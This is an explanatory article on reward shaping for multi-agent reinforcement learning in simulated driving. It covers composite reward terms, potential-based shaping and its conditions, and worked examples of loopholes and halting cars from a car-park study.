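# Reward shaping and unintended selfish or cooperative behaviour in multi-agent driving

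## Composite rewards and several cars learning at once

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program receives a number, called the reward, after each action and gradually shifts towards the actions that bring larger rewards. Researchers use it to teach simulated cars to steer, merge, cross junctions and park. In driving, somebody has to write the reward by hand, because no single quantity in a simulator measures good driving. Designers usually add up several terms, such as a small reward for getting closer to the destination, a small penalty for each moment that passes, and a large penalty for a crash. Each term looks sensible alone, but the sum can reward unwanted behaviour. The difficulty grows when many cars learn on the same roads, since a term that improves one car's driving may also lead it to block another car or cut it off. Research on reward shaping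 in multi-agent driving examines the behaviour these sums produce, including behaviour that looks selfish or cooperative though no designer asked for it.

### One car and one parking space

Suppose a single car has to park in a free space on the far side of a car park. Its state at each moment is its position, heading and speed, along with whatever is near it. The car takes an action, here how much to accelerate and turn, and the simulator computes the next state and returns a reward. The rule that picks an action for each state is called the policy, and is now usually a neural network. An episode is one run, which ends when the car parks, crashes or runs out of time. The states, the actions, the reward and the rule for the next state together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical framework for reinforcement learning.

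Training does not aim at the largest next reward. It aims at the largest return, which is the sum of the rewards over the episode, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Small changes in the discount factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1, matter a good deal. If parking earns a reward of 1 and the drive takes 60 steps, the reward's discounted value at the start is about 0.94 when γ = 0.999 but less than 0.01 when γ = 0.92. At the lower value, the return gives the car almost no incentive to set out. Tanner (2022), in *Multi-Agent Car Parking using Reinforcement Learning*, trained seven simulated cars at a range of discount factors and found that the crash rate fell from 4.41% to 2.04% as γ rose from 0.92 to 0.9998.

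### Adding up the terms

A composite reward is a weighted sum:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

Each f measures one thing about the current step, and each w is a weight the designer chooses. A progress term rewards the car for moving closer to its goal. Without it, a car that has never parked has no signal about which direction is better. A time term subtracts a small amount at every step, so shorter trips score higher. A reversing term discourages driving backwards for long stretches. A crash term subtracts a large amount once, at the moment of impact. A smoothness term subtracts more the harder the car turns, and some designers also apply it to sudden changes of speed.

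Some of these terms measure the outcome the designer is after, and these form the task reward. For the parking car, that is ending up in the space without having hit anything. The others are shaping terms, which are there to guide or speed up learning. Progress is the clear case, since nobody wants a car that is merely halfway to a space. (One special form, potential-based shaping, provably leaves the best policies unchanged.)

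The time term is harder to classify as either a training aid or part of the desired outcome. Tanner includes it so that the best policy reaches the space in the fewest steps, but a driver in a hurry also values arriving quickly for its own sake. Similarly, an engineer may reward smoothness only to help training, while a passenger with a bad back may care about it more than anything else in the ride.

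The line between shaping and the true reward is even less clear on public roads, because there is no agreed true reward to check a term against. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, looked for standards that a designer could copy and found almost none. The safety standards they examined, ISO 26262 and SOTIF, do not define safe driving in a form that fits into a reward. They also found no universal definition of progress, and the prevailing industry standard for comfort concerns vibration that reaches the passenger's spine. Designers fill the gap differently. Many subtract the same amount for a slow bump as for hitting a pedestrian at speed, while one formula makes the deduction grow with the square of the car's speed. Calling a term "only shaping" is therefore a claim about what driving is for, which another designer may reasonably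 reject. The distinction remains useful as long as the designer states which terms count as the outcome.

Which terms do designers actually use? Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, went through about 100 papers that use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and listed the works behind each kind of term. Counting those works gives a rough order of popularity:

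| Term | What it rewards or penalises | Works |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Hitting a vehicle, person or object | 72 |
| Speed | Keeping to a desired speed | 59 |
| Deviation | Drifting from the lane centre or planned path | 38 |
| Heading | Pointing along the lane or towards the next waypoint | 31 |
| Goal | Reaching the destination | 26 |
| Steering | Large or abrupt steering | 21 |
| Travel | Moving forward along the way to the goal | 14 |
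| Infraction | Running red lights, ignoring stop signs and the like | 7 |

Fewer than half as many works reward arriving as reward holding a speed. Separate penalties for time are rare. Four works penalise running out of time, and a penalty for every step appears only among the miscellaneous terms, presumably because the speed term already discourages delay. The table has no row for reversing or giving way, partly because Delavari and colleagues reviewed only work in which a single car learns. They also list heavy reliance on scripted traffic among the field's limitations. A car that learns in scripted traffic never meets another learner whose behaviour changes in response to its own.

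### When the other cars learn too

When several cars learn at once, the problem becomes a stochastic game. The state covers all the cars, each car chooses its own action, and the next state depends on all the actions together. Each car has its own reward and so its own return, which depends on what all the cars do. A policy that parks well in an empty aisle can receive a crash penalty in the same aisle if another car pulls out.

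Sharif and Marijan (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Policies*, set up CARLA in this way, with each car seeing only the image from its own front camera. Their composite reward subtracts 50 for a collision and 0.5 for going off the road, and adds 10 times the sum of the car's speed and the distance it has gained toward its goal. It also includes a constant meant to get stuck cars moving. Sharif and Marijan disabled reverse gear, so the reward needs no reversing term. The weights are hard to interpret without knowing the units. If speed is in metres per second, a single step at 5 m/s would add 50 for speed, as much as a collision subtracts. For the same reason, a crash penalty of 50 in one study can be compared with a crash penalty of 1 in another only after working through the rest of each reward.

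The simplest way to train cars in a stochastic game is to treat them as independent learners. Each car maximises its own return and treats the others as part of the environment, so any single-car algorithm works with little alteration. But the other cars are learning too, so the environment keeps changing, and behaviour that earned a high return earlier in training may stop doing so. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

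Independent learners often share one policy. If all the cars have the same controls and reward function, a single network can drive all of them and learn from their combined experience. Their interests remain separate, because each car still collects its own return, and when one car delays another, the delay lowers only the other car's return.

Cars that learn at the same time may settle into a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no car can gain by changing only its own policy. For example, when two cars approach a near parking space and a far one, car A might take the near space and car B the far one. B gains nothing by switching, since it would arrive second or hit A. The reverse can also be an equilibrium. An equilibrium need not be good for any car, because some improvements require two cars to change their policies at once. Independent learning is also not guaranteed to reach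 an equilibrium.

### A simulated car park

Tanner built a small simulation that provides numerical results for many of these questions. One person did the work with modest computing resources, as a supervised project at the University of Warwick, but the paper reports all of its weights.

The cars drive on an open square with parking spaces around it and no lanes or road rules. In the standard configuration, 16 stationary cars fill roughly half the spaces, and up to seven learning cars start from scattered positions. A fifth of the starts put a car close to its goal, and another fifth are meant to put it on a collision course with another learner. A car's episode ends when it parks, hits something or reaches 200 steps, and then it starts again elsewhere. Each car observes where its space is, where walls are close, and the position, heading, speed and goal of the single nearest car.

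The cars are independent learners that share a policy. They are trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and limits how far the policy can move in one update. Training seven cars took about 16 million steps. Tanner turned off learning for the last fifth of each run and took the measurements during that period.

With fixed goals, the simulator assigns each car its own parking space, so cars never compete for one. With changeable goals, a car declares a target space, which nearby cars may see, and can later switch to another. In the best configurations, seven cars parked in 98.1% of episodes with fixed goals and 99.5% with changeable goals. Tanner suggests that changeable goals do better because a car can pick the closest space and so has less distance in which to hit something.

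The appendix gives two sets of weights. Early runs with one car and an older algorithm used the code defaults, while the PPO runs with fixed goals used different values. For terms that apply at every step, the designer sets a total for the whole episode, and the program divides it by the maximum number of steps.

| Term | Code default | PPO runs | PPO value per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the space | +10 | +1 | once |
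| Crash | −10 | −1 | once |
| Time | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.001 |
| Progress (towards or away) | ±1 | ±0.15 | ±0.00075 |
| Reversing | 0 | −0.1 | −0.0005 |
| Smoothness | 0 | −0.05 | −0.00025 × size of turn |

The multi-car runs did have a reversing penalty, although the defaults set it to zero and Tanner's main description of the rewards omits it. If the penalty is the same for every reversing step, a car that drove backwards for a whole episode would lose only 0.1, a tenth of the reward for parking. The progress term is also larger than the time term in the defaults but smaller in the PPO runs, which affects which routes earn the most reward.

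When goals can change, a car also loses 0.002 for each step it continues without a declared goal and 0.05 for changing or dropping one. The 0.05 deduction equals the time penalty for 50 steps of delay. In some runs, Tanner also penalised a car for keeping a goal when another car was closer to it.

### Four causes of bad behaviour

When a trained car does something its designer dislikes, the fault may be in the reward or in the training. These faults need opposite fixes, but they are easy to confuse because the car's behaviour looks the same in either case.

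A loophole is unwanted behaviour that earns more reward than the behaviour the designer wants. Abouelazm and colleagues point to rewards that measure progress by speed or distance travelled. A car can collect such a reward while driving away from its destination. If arriving also ends the episode, a car that circles the block until time runs out may well earn more than one that arrives.

Even when every term in a reward measures something sensible, a wrong weight makes some terms count too much relative to others. Abouelazm and colleagues take an example from earlier work by Knox and colleagues, in which a stationary obstacle blocks the road. A human driver would wait, but the simulated car may earn a higher reward by driving into the obstacle, because the penalty for lack of progress, summed over a long wait, exceeds the penalty for a collision. This cannot happen in Tanner's car park, because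 the time penalty for waiting out all 200 steps is 0.2, while the penalty for a crash is 1.

A missing term leaves something that matters out of the reward. Abouelazm and colleagues cite nine papers whose rewards contain nothing about comfort, and a car trained on such a reward can brake and swerve harshly without penalty. With several cars, a reward can also leave out a car's effect on its neighbours. Tanner's reward for fixed goals includes no such effect apart from the crash penalty, so a car that blocks an aisle for 50 steps is penalised for its own 50 steps but not for those of the cars it holds up. There is little difference between a missing term and a wrongly weighted one. Tanner's reversing term, for example, is missing in one column of the table and small in the other.

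In a training failure, by contrast, the reward ranks the behaviours correctly but the car has not found the better one. Training is at fault if the desired behaviour would have scored higher under the same reward. Otherwise the reward is at fault, and more training will only make the car better at the unwanted behaviour.

Tanner's cars, some of which learned to stand still until the episode ended, show how the test works. With the PPO weights, and ignoring discounting and the small penalty for turning, a car that approaches steadily and parks after 60 steps scores 1 − 0.060 + 0.045 = 0.985. A car that never moves scores −0.2, and one that approaches for 20 steps and then crashes scores about −1.005. Standing still scores better than crashing but much worse than parking, so halting is a training failure. It is an understandable one, because a car that moves early in training mostly crashes,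 and standing still is the first improvement it finds by trial and error.

The experimental results match the arithmetic. With the same reward and the same total number of training steps, a lone car parked in 30.9% of episodes, while two cars parked in 99.3%. Tanner looked through the reward curves by hand and attributes the difference to a busier car park providing more varied situations to learn from. That seems plausible, though no separate experiment isolates this effect.

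The test has to take into account what the car could have done. In Tanner's earlier runs with the older algorithm and 35 parked cars, the learner also halted. Its total reward mostly settled between 0 and 2, where parking would have brought about 10. This car could sense how far away an obstacle was but not in which direction, and Tanner argues that stopping was the best policy available on that information. The low reward therefore reflects the limited sensor rather than another training failure, and neither longer training nor a new set of weights would have supplied the missing information.

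When several cars learn at once, asking whether the intended driving would score higher also requires specifying which cars change their behaviour. If one car would score higher by driving as the designer wants while the others drive as before, its training has fallen short. If it would score higher only when the others change too, the cars may already be in a Nash equilibrium, where no car can raise its own return by changing alone, so training each one further on its own return gives no incentive to change.

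## Rewards for approaching the goal and penalties for time

Without a reward for progress, a car must park by accident before it can learn anything about how to park. Tanner's simplest car park has one car, no obstacles and a grid of 5,476 positions. The car moves one position at a time, so random driving seldom ends in the right space. Researchers call a reward this rare "sparse" and one that gives feedback after every step "dense".

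Tanner's progress term adds a fixed amount m for each step that brings the car nearer to its space and subtracts m for each step that takes it farther away. The time term subtracts t at every step. Some cars still learned needlessly long paths, which Tanner traced to the relative size of the two terms. If m is larger than t, the car gains net reward on every step that brings it closer, so it can earn more by taking more of them. Tanner suggests that the cars did this by zig-zagging so that each step still brought them closer. Tanner therefore requires m to be smaller than t, but does not give the weights used in the runs that prompted this rule.

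### How a zig-zag can earn more

Suppose the space is 20 units away and, for illustration, m = 0.05 and t = 0.02. A car that drives straight there at one unit per step takes 20 steps and nets 0.03 on each, for a total of 0.6. A car that weaves, gaining half a unit per step, takes 40 steps. It also nets 0.03 on each, so the worse route earns 1.2, twice as much as the direct one.

This problem arises because the progress term rewards the direction of a step and ignores its length. Driving straight at half speed takes 40 steps and earns 1.2, just as weaving does. In Tanner's PPO runs, the cars could move forward at speeds from 1 to 4, so a car could have prolonged its approach by driving slowly.

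Subtracting m for moving away prevents a car from gaining reward by rocking back and forth in equal steps, since the gain and loss of m cancel and the time penalty remains. The car can still gain reward with unequal steps. If it backs off in one long step and returns in three short ones, it ends where it started with a gain of 2m − 4t, which is 0.02 with these weights. It could repeat this until the episode ended. Tanner's rule removes both incentives, because when m is below t, every approaching step loses reward overall, and so does the loop.

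So far the example leaves out the reward for parking. Call this bonus B, and suppose it arrives on the step after the last movement. Write d = m − t. With the discount factor γ, a route of N steps that gets closer every time has the return

R(N) = d(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᴺ⁻¹) + γᴺB

The bracket is a geometric series with the sum (1 − γᴺ)/(1 − γ). Substituting and collecting the terms that contain γᴺ gives

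R(N) = d/(1 − γ) + γᴺ[B − d/(1 − γ)]

The length of the route now appears only in γᴺ, which shrinks as N grows. If the square bracket is positive, a longer route lowers the return. If it is negative, a longer route raises it. The longer route therefore pays only when

m − t > (1 − γ)B

Each extra step earns the car m − t but delays the bonus, which reduces the bonus's value by a fraction 1 − γ. With B = 10 and γ = 0.999, the threshold is 0.01. In the example, m − t is 0.03, well above the threshold, and the full returns are about 10.40 for the direct route and 10.78 for the zig-zag. If m is reduced to 0.025, it still exceeds t and so violates Tanner's rule, but the difference of 0.005 is below the threshold, and the direct route has the higher return, 9.90 against 9.80. Following the rule is therefore sufficient but not necessary to remove the incentive for this kind of zig-zag. Without discounting,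 the threshold is zero and the rule is both sufficient and necessary.

Tanner's default weights in the code, about 0.0118 for m and 0.0059 for t, violate the rule. But the early runs with those defaults used a discount factor of 0.9 and a bonus of 10, so the threshold was 1, far above the difference between m and t. Even with a discount factor of 0.999, the threshold would have been 0.01, still larger than the difference. If the long paths appeared under these defaults, they were a training failure and not a loophole, because the direct route already scored higher. The advantage was small from a distance, though. At γ = 0.9, a car 60 steps from its space loses less than 0.02 by taking 20 extra steps, which is a weak learning signal.

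The rule is also limited to routes that, like the zig-zag, approach the space throughout. A car that has to get round an obstacle may need to drive away first. With the PPO weights, where m is 0.00075 and t is 0.001, a 30-step route that always gets closer earns −0.0075 from progress and time. A 28-step route that leads away for 4 steps and then approaches for 24 earns −0.013. Receiving the parking bonus earlier makes up only about 0.002 of the 0.0055 gap, so the longer route has the higher return even though m is smaller than t.

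### Paying for distance gained

A better remedy is to reward the car in proportion to the distance it gains towards the goal and penalise it at the same rate for distance it loses. At 0.05 per unit, the car receives 0.05 on each of the direct route's 20 steps and 0.025 on each of the zig-zag's 40. Both routes total 1.0 for the same 20 units of progress, so only the time penalty makes their returns differ.

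| | Direct | Zig-zag |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 20 | 40 |
| Time cost | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| Progress at 0.05 per step nearer | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Total with that payment | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Progress at 0.05 per unit gained | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total with that payment | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Charging for lost ground matters as much as measuring it, as an early experiment with a simulated bicycle showed. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wanted a program to balance on a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded riding towards the goal and did not penalise riding away. The bicycle went round in circles, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres, about its starting point. On each lap it collected reward for the part that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back. (Some later accounts place the circles near the goal, but the original passage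 puts them around the start.)

Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduce the problem to a short chain of states. The agent loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1 each time. Without discounting or a time limit, the agent can earn more than the goal's 100 points by repeating these two moves enough times. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, the same pair of moves loses 2.

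*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a study of rewards written by language models, warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer trajectories or a delayed finish. A bonus that the agent can collect only once, such as one for reaching the right aisle, does not accumulate. It can still change which route is best, because a route through that aisle earns a bonus that other routes do not.

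### Why the payments cancel

Payment for distance gained is an example of potential-based shaping. The designer gives every state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to the next state s′ the amount

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For the parking car, Φ can be defined as −0.05 times the distance to the space, so the potential is −1 at the start and 0 in the space. With γ = 1, F is exactly 0.05 for each unit of distance the car moves closer to the space.

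Over an episode, nearly all of these payments cancel. Here are the discounted payments for three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃:

- Step 1: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- Step 2: γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- Step 3: γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

The potentials of s₁ and s₂ each appear once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel. This leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀), or γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) over N steps. The first term depends on where the episode ends and the second on where it starts, and neither depends on the path between. In the example, the shaping rewards on every route that ends in parking add up to 0 − (−1) = 1, however indirect the route is.

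Single steps around a loop can earn a positive shaping reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, so it is too strong to say, as people sometimes do, that a loop earns no shaping reward. Take the parking car with γ = 0.999. If it stands still at the start, it receives 0.999 × (−1) + 1 = 0.001 at every step. If it stood there forever, these discounted rewards would add up to 1, the same total shaping reward it would get by driving to the space. It would also miss the bonus for parking and keep receiving the time penalty.

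### The theorem and its conditions

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding a potential-based term to the reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged. This holds for any potential, even a poorly chosen one, and the designer does not need to know how the environment works.

The proof takes only a few lines. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return if the car takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits this return into the next reward r and everything that follows:

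Q(s, a) = E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)]

E is the average over the possible next states, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add and subtract γΦ(s′) inside the average:

Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max(Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

This is also a Bellman equation, for the reward r + F, and its solution is the old Q minus Φ(s). Φ(s) does not depend on the car's action, so subtracting it cannot change which action has the highest value.

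Klassen notes that the same identity holds for every policy, not only the best ones. A policy that is nearly optimal before shaping therefore falls short of the optimum by the same margin afterwards. This is useful in driving, where nobody expects a neural network to reach the exact optimum.

The result comes with conditions:

- The potential depends only on the state, and its values are bounded.
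- The shaping term uses the same γ as the learner.
- If there is no discounting, every policy must eventually reach a final state, where the potential is zero and no more reward arrives.
- There is one learner in an environment whose rules stay fixed. (With several learners, the corresponding result concerns their Nash equilibria.)

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling the reward by a positive factor, no other transformation of this type is safe without further assumptions about the environment. Other shaping terms can still be harmless when such assumptions hold. Tanner's fixed reward for approaching the space is not potential-based, but with m below t it causes no trouble among routes that always approach the space. The parked car that forces a short detour violates that assumption about the car park.

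A time penalty, by contrast, has to stay in the task reward. Moving it into the potential would leave the best policies unchanged, so it could not make the car prefer a faster route. The same applies to any other goal the designer wants the car to pursue.

### How the guarantee fails in practice

The end term γᴺΦ(s_N) can depend on whether the car parks, crashes or runs out of time. The car's actions influence how and where the episode ends, so this term can change which policy is best.

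*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a small counterexample. From one state, the agent can move to either of two final states. The first has no reward and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting potential is zero, so with shaping, moving to the first state is worth 1,000γ and moving to the second is worth 100 + 10γ. For any γ above 10/99 (roughly 0.1), the agent chooses the final state with no reward.

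Setting the potential to zero in whichever state an episode ends solves the problem, and the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. Grześ had earlier proposed dropping the shaping reward on the last step, but that only moves the problem back one step, because the states just before the end can have equally misleading potentials.

If the car crashes in the car park 10 units from its space, where the potential would normally be −0.5, the correct shaping reward for the crash is positive, about 0.5 if the state just before it was equally far away. This reward only brings the total shaping reward up to what every other policy receives, and the crash penalty in the task reward still applies in full. A designer could easily mistake the positive shaping reward for a bug and remove it. A crash far from the space would then be penalised more than one close to it,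 which may be sensible but changes the task.

A mismatch between discount factors is harder to spot. The simple scheme of 0.05 per unit gained corresponds to shaping with γ = 1, while the learner typically discounts at 0.99 or so. The difference between the two is easy to calculate:

Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The term in square brackets is the correct shaping term. The remainder is an additional reward at every step, here a penalty proportional to the remaining distance. For a car 20 units from the goal, this penalty is 0.001 per step when γ = 0.999, a twentieth of the example's time penalty. When γ = 0.95, it is 0.05 per step, more than twice the time penalty. This larger penalty gives the car a reason to get close to the goal early, even by a route that takes longer overall.

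Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020), in *SAT-MARL*, used such a mismatch. They trained up to eight agents to carry items between machines in a simulated factory, mostly computing the shaping with a discount factor of 1.0 while the learners used 0.95. They judged the practical effect negligible in their case, based on a further experiment with matching factors. That experiment also used a different number of agents and added an emergency signal, so it does not isolate the effect of the discount factor. They had also put the whole reward into the potential, including completed items and elapsed steps, which leaves no separate task reward for the theorem to preserve. Their result is therefore weak evidence that a mismatch is harmless elsewhere.

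Some designers want to reward things that the current state does not show. For example, a car looking for a free space might earn a bonus for exploring parts of the car park it has not yet seen, which depends on where it has been. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to potentials that may depend on the whole history of training, provided that episodes end and the potential meets a condition when they do. It also gives methods for converting an existing bonus into this form, as long as the bonus does not depend on what the agent does later. The tests used two small grid worlds, so nothing yet shows how well the conversion works for driving.

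Harutyunyan and colleagues published a method in 2015 that was supposed to turn any ordinary shaping reward into a potential-based one. As Forbes and colleagues recount, Behboudian and colleagues proved in 2022 that it guarantees only that the first action of an episode is optimal under the original reward, and that later actions may be worse. Their simpler alternative shrinks the shaping reward to zero during training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes this as guaranteeing that the best policies are unchanged by the end of training. In the zig-zag example, m would be lowered gradually, and the direct route would become the better one as soon as m − t dropped below the threshold. The car would still need enough training after that to abandon the habit, and Forbes and colleagues object that the method loses the help of the shaping reward for part of training.

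Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem only covers how policies rank and doesn't guarantee that the car will find a good one. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for some learning algorithms, a learner with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped learner whose initial Q estimates include the potential. For these algorithms, the potential therefore acts as an initial guess about which states are good.

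How much shaping helps depends on how well the potential is estimated. The ideal potential is the best return obtainable from each state, which is what the learner is trying to find out. Ng and colleagues approximated it in a grid world where each move earns a reward of −1 and succeeds with a probability of 0.8, and otherwise goes in a random direction. Their estimate was minus the number of moves to the goal divided by 0.8. Such an estimate is easy to write down for a grid, but much harder for a car park full of moving cars.

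In driving, distance to the goal is the usual estimate of progress, but it can be a poor one. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) reports that simple rewards based on this distance often fail because the learner gets stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves. If a parked car is directly between the learner and its space, driving up to it reduces the distance, and every way round it increases the distance at first. Under potential-based shaping, going round still has the highest return if the space is worth reaching at all. But a car that has never completed the detour has only tried its first few steps, which lost reward.

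Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, but a neural network may not learn that policy. Ritz and colleagues note that there is no proof that deep Q-networks, which estimate Q with a neural network, reach the best policy with or without shaping. Tanner's PPO cars had no such guarantee either. The potential-based form still helps a designer narrow down the cause of a detour. If the term is correctly implemented and the car still takes a detour, the cause lies in the task reward or the training, and changing the size of the progress term cannot lower the detour's total reward relative to that of the direct route.

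## Crash, reversing and smoothness penalties

A penalty seldom rules out a behaviour, because a car that maximises its return will accept the penalty whenever it gains more in exchange. In Tanner's PPO runs, a crash incurs a penalty of 1 and each step of delay a penalty of 0.001, so avoiding a certain crash is worth up to 1,000 steps of delay. Only the ratio between the weights matters, so multiplying every weight by ten leaves the trade-offs unchanged.

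Published driving rewards differ enormously in the price they put on a crash. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reconstructed the rewards from ten papers, mostly with help from the people who had designed them. Dividing the crash penalty in four of those rewards by another weight in the same reward gives these rates:

| Task | Crash penalty | Equivalent under the same reward |
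|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | about 2,326 at 1.35 m/s | 39 minutes of delay |
| Crossing an intersection | 10 | 200 seconds of delay |
| Driving round a roundabout | 10 | 0.2 seconds of driving at the best-rewarded speed |
| Original CARLA benchmark | 0.00002 for total damage | 0.02 mm of progress |

A crash usually also ends the episode, which can matter more than the penalty. The CARLA reward gives 1 point per metre, so a car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route misses out on the 500 points it could still have earned. But when most steps have a negative reward, as in Tanner's car park, a crash spares the car the remaining time penalties, which slightly offsets the crash penalty.

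### Waiting, trying and crashing

Suppose parking earns 10, crashing costs 10, and waiting until the episode ends costs H in total. If an attempt to park succeeds with probability p and otherwise ends in a crash, its expected reward, ignoring the time it takes, is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Waiting earns −H. Trying is therefore better when

p > (10 − H)/20

With the rewards for parking and crashing held fixed, H determines when a car should try to park. At H = 0.5, the default in Tanner's code, trying is better than waiting only if the chance of success is above 47.5%. At H = 6, the threshold falls to 20%. A car with a 30% chance of parking should therefore stay still at H = 0.5 and try at H = 6. When H exceeds 10, even a certain crash is better than waiting, and crashing sooner is better than crashing later. At H = 12, a car with no route to any space should therefore drive into the nearest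 wall.

A designer can change H without meaning to. With a penalty of 0.05 per step, extending the limit from 100 to 300 steps raises H from 5 to 15, and crashing becomes better than waiting. Tanner's fixed totals for the whole episode avoid this. Discounting also caps H, at 5 for the same penalty with γ = 0.99 and at 50 with γ = 0.999.

One of the rewards that Knox and colleagues reconstructed is wrongly weighted, because the total penalty for waiting can far exceed the penalty for crashing. The car loses 50 for a crash, but it also loses reward for every second it spends below its desired speed. They estimate that standing still until the 360-second limit earns −3,711, so the car would lose far less reward by crashing immediately. The estimate assumes that the desired speed stays at 60 km/h, although the car's own actions can change it.

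Reasonable weights can cause the opposite problem, a car that stops moving. With H = 0.5, a beginner that succeeds in 10% of attempts has an expected reward of −8 from trying and −0.5 from waiting. For an expert that succeeds in 98% of attempts, the expected reward from trying is 9.6. The reward strongly favours becoming an expert, but a beginner that stops moving no longer gets the practice it needs to become one.

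### Why cars halted in the car park

Tanner's early runs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated returns for every combination of state and action. The learner among 35 parked cars could not sense an obstacle's direction, and it halted even when it was heading away from one. Halting has the higher expected return if the car's average chance of parking, across the cases that look alike to it, is below 47.5%. The behaviour can therefore arise without the pessimistic assumption that Tanner describes, namely that moving might cause a crash.

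Tanner also gave one version of the car its previous sensor reading, which might have let it work out an obstacle's direction. That version's return ended up near −10, the penalty for crashing, perhaps because the extra reading greatly increased the number of states it had to learn about.

Better information alone might not have solved the problem. Tanner changed the sensor and the learning algorithm together, so the later success of the PPO cars does not show which change was responsible. A lone PPO car also halted in crowded car parks, though it could observe the position and heading of the nearest car. With more than about 16 parked cars, it parked in 0% of episodes. Tanner's explanation is that a space with neighbours on both sides is hard to enter without a crash, so a car early in training almost never reaches it and has little success to reinforce.

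Seven cars learning together, with the same reward and sensors as the lone car, learned to park in crowded tests with up to 29 parked cars. A successful policy was therefore possible, and the lone car halted because its training failed to find one. The comparison is not quite even because the lone car trained for 6 million steps and the seven cars for 16 million between them. But the lone car also did far worse in the earlier comparison, where the total number of steps was equal.

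Raising the penalty for waiting, H, might get such a car moving. With the PPO weights, the car needs a 40% chance of parking before trying has a better expected reward than waiting. Raising H from 0.2 to 0.9 would lower this threshold to 5%. However, the higher penalty would still apply after training, so an experienced car would take risks that it should refuse.

Better information can improve driving without any change in the penalties. When Tanner let each of the seven cars see its nearest neighbour's goal, the share of episodes that ended in parking rose from 95.2% to 98.1%, averaged over six runs. A designer who saw only the lower figure might have raised the crash penalty, although part of the problem was that the cars could not tell where their neighbours were going. However, cars that tracked two or more neighbours parked less often than cars that tracked one.

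### The price of turning

In one experiment, Tanner subtracted a smoothness penalty at every step:

(k/τ)|v||ω|

Here v is the car's speed, ω is how far it turns in that step, τ is the maximum number of steps in an episode, and k sets the strength of the penalty. Seven cars trained for 16 million steps at each value of k. As k increased, the cars turned less and drove more slowly, but they crashed more often. Tanner attributes the crashes to the cars being less likely to make the sharp turns that would have got them out of danger.

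However, the formula penalises the total amount of turning, regardless of how sharp each turn is. At a constant speed, turning 8 units in one step incurs the same penalty as turning 1 unit in each of eight steps. A car that swerves round a hazard and straightens up again therefore receives a penalty for both movements, even if it makes them gently. Squaring the turn in each step would give a penalty of 64 for the sharp turn and 8 for the gradual one. The roundabout reward in the table above squares the steering angle in this way.

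Whether the extra crashes were acceptable depends on what the smoothness term is for. Knox and colleagues distinguish terms that measure outcomes people want from terms that only stand in for good driving. Trading one wanted outcome for another can be an improvement if the weights are right, but optimising a stand-in can make the driving worse. If smoothness matters for passengers' comfort, a designer might accept a few more crashes in a simulator. But Tanner introduced the penalty to make driving safer, and crashes increased, so by that measure a weight of zero would have been better.

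Training may still have been partly at fault. A car that crashes when it could have parked loses about 2, so a rise of one percentage point in the crash rate lowers the average return by about 0.02. On a 60-step drive with τ = 200 and an average |v||ω| of 1, eliminating all turning would add 0.3k to the return. This would outweigh a one-point rise in the crash rate only if k were above about 0.07. If crashes increased at lower values of k, the cars were losing return, which points to a training failure. Tanner gives the crash rates for these runs but not the returns needed to check this.

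Tanner also tried to improve safety without adding a penalty, by enlarging the outline that the simulator uses to detect collisions during training. The cars learned to keep farther from their neighbours, but they parked less often.

### Reversing and turning round

A reversing penalty discourages a car from using reverse as an ordinary way to travel. A simulated car may sense behind it as well as ahead, so without the penalty it has little reason to prefer driving forwards. But the penalty also applies to useful reversing, such as backing into a space, making a three-point turn, leaving a dead end or straightening up after a crooked entry.

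With Tanner's PPO weights, the penalty per step, including time, is 0.0015 in reverse and 0.001 forwards. If progress towards the space is otherwise equal, ten reverse steps incur the same penalty as fifteen forward steps. Reversing away from the space also loses progress reward, which raises the penalty to 0.00225 per step. This is nine times the net penalty for a forward step towards the space, because the time, reversing and progress terms all penalise the same movement.

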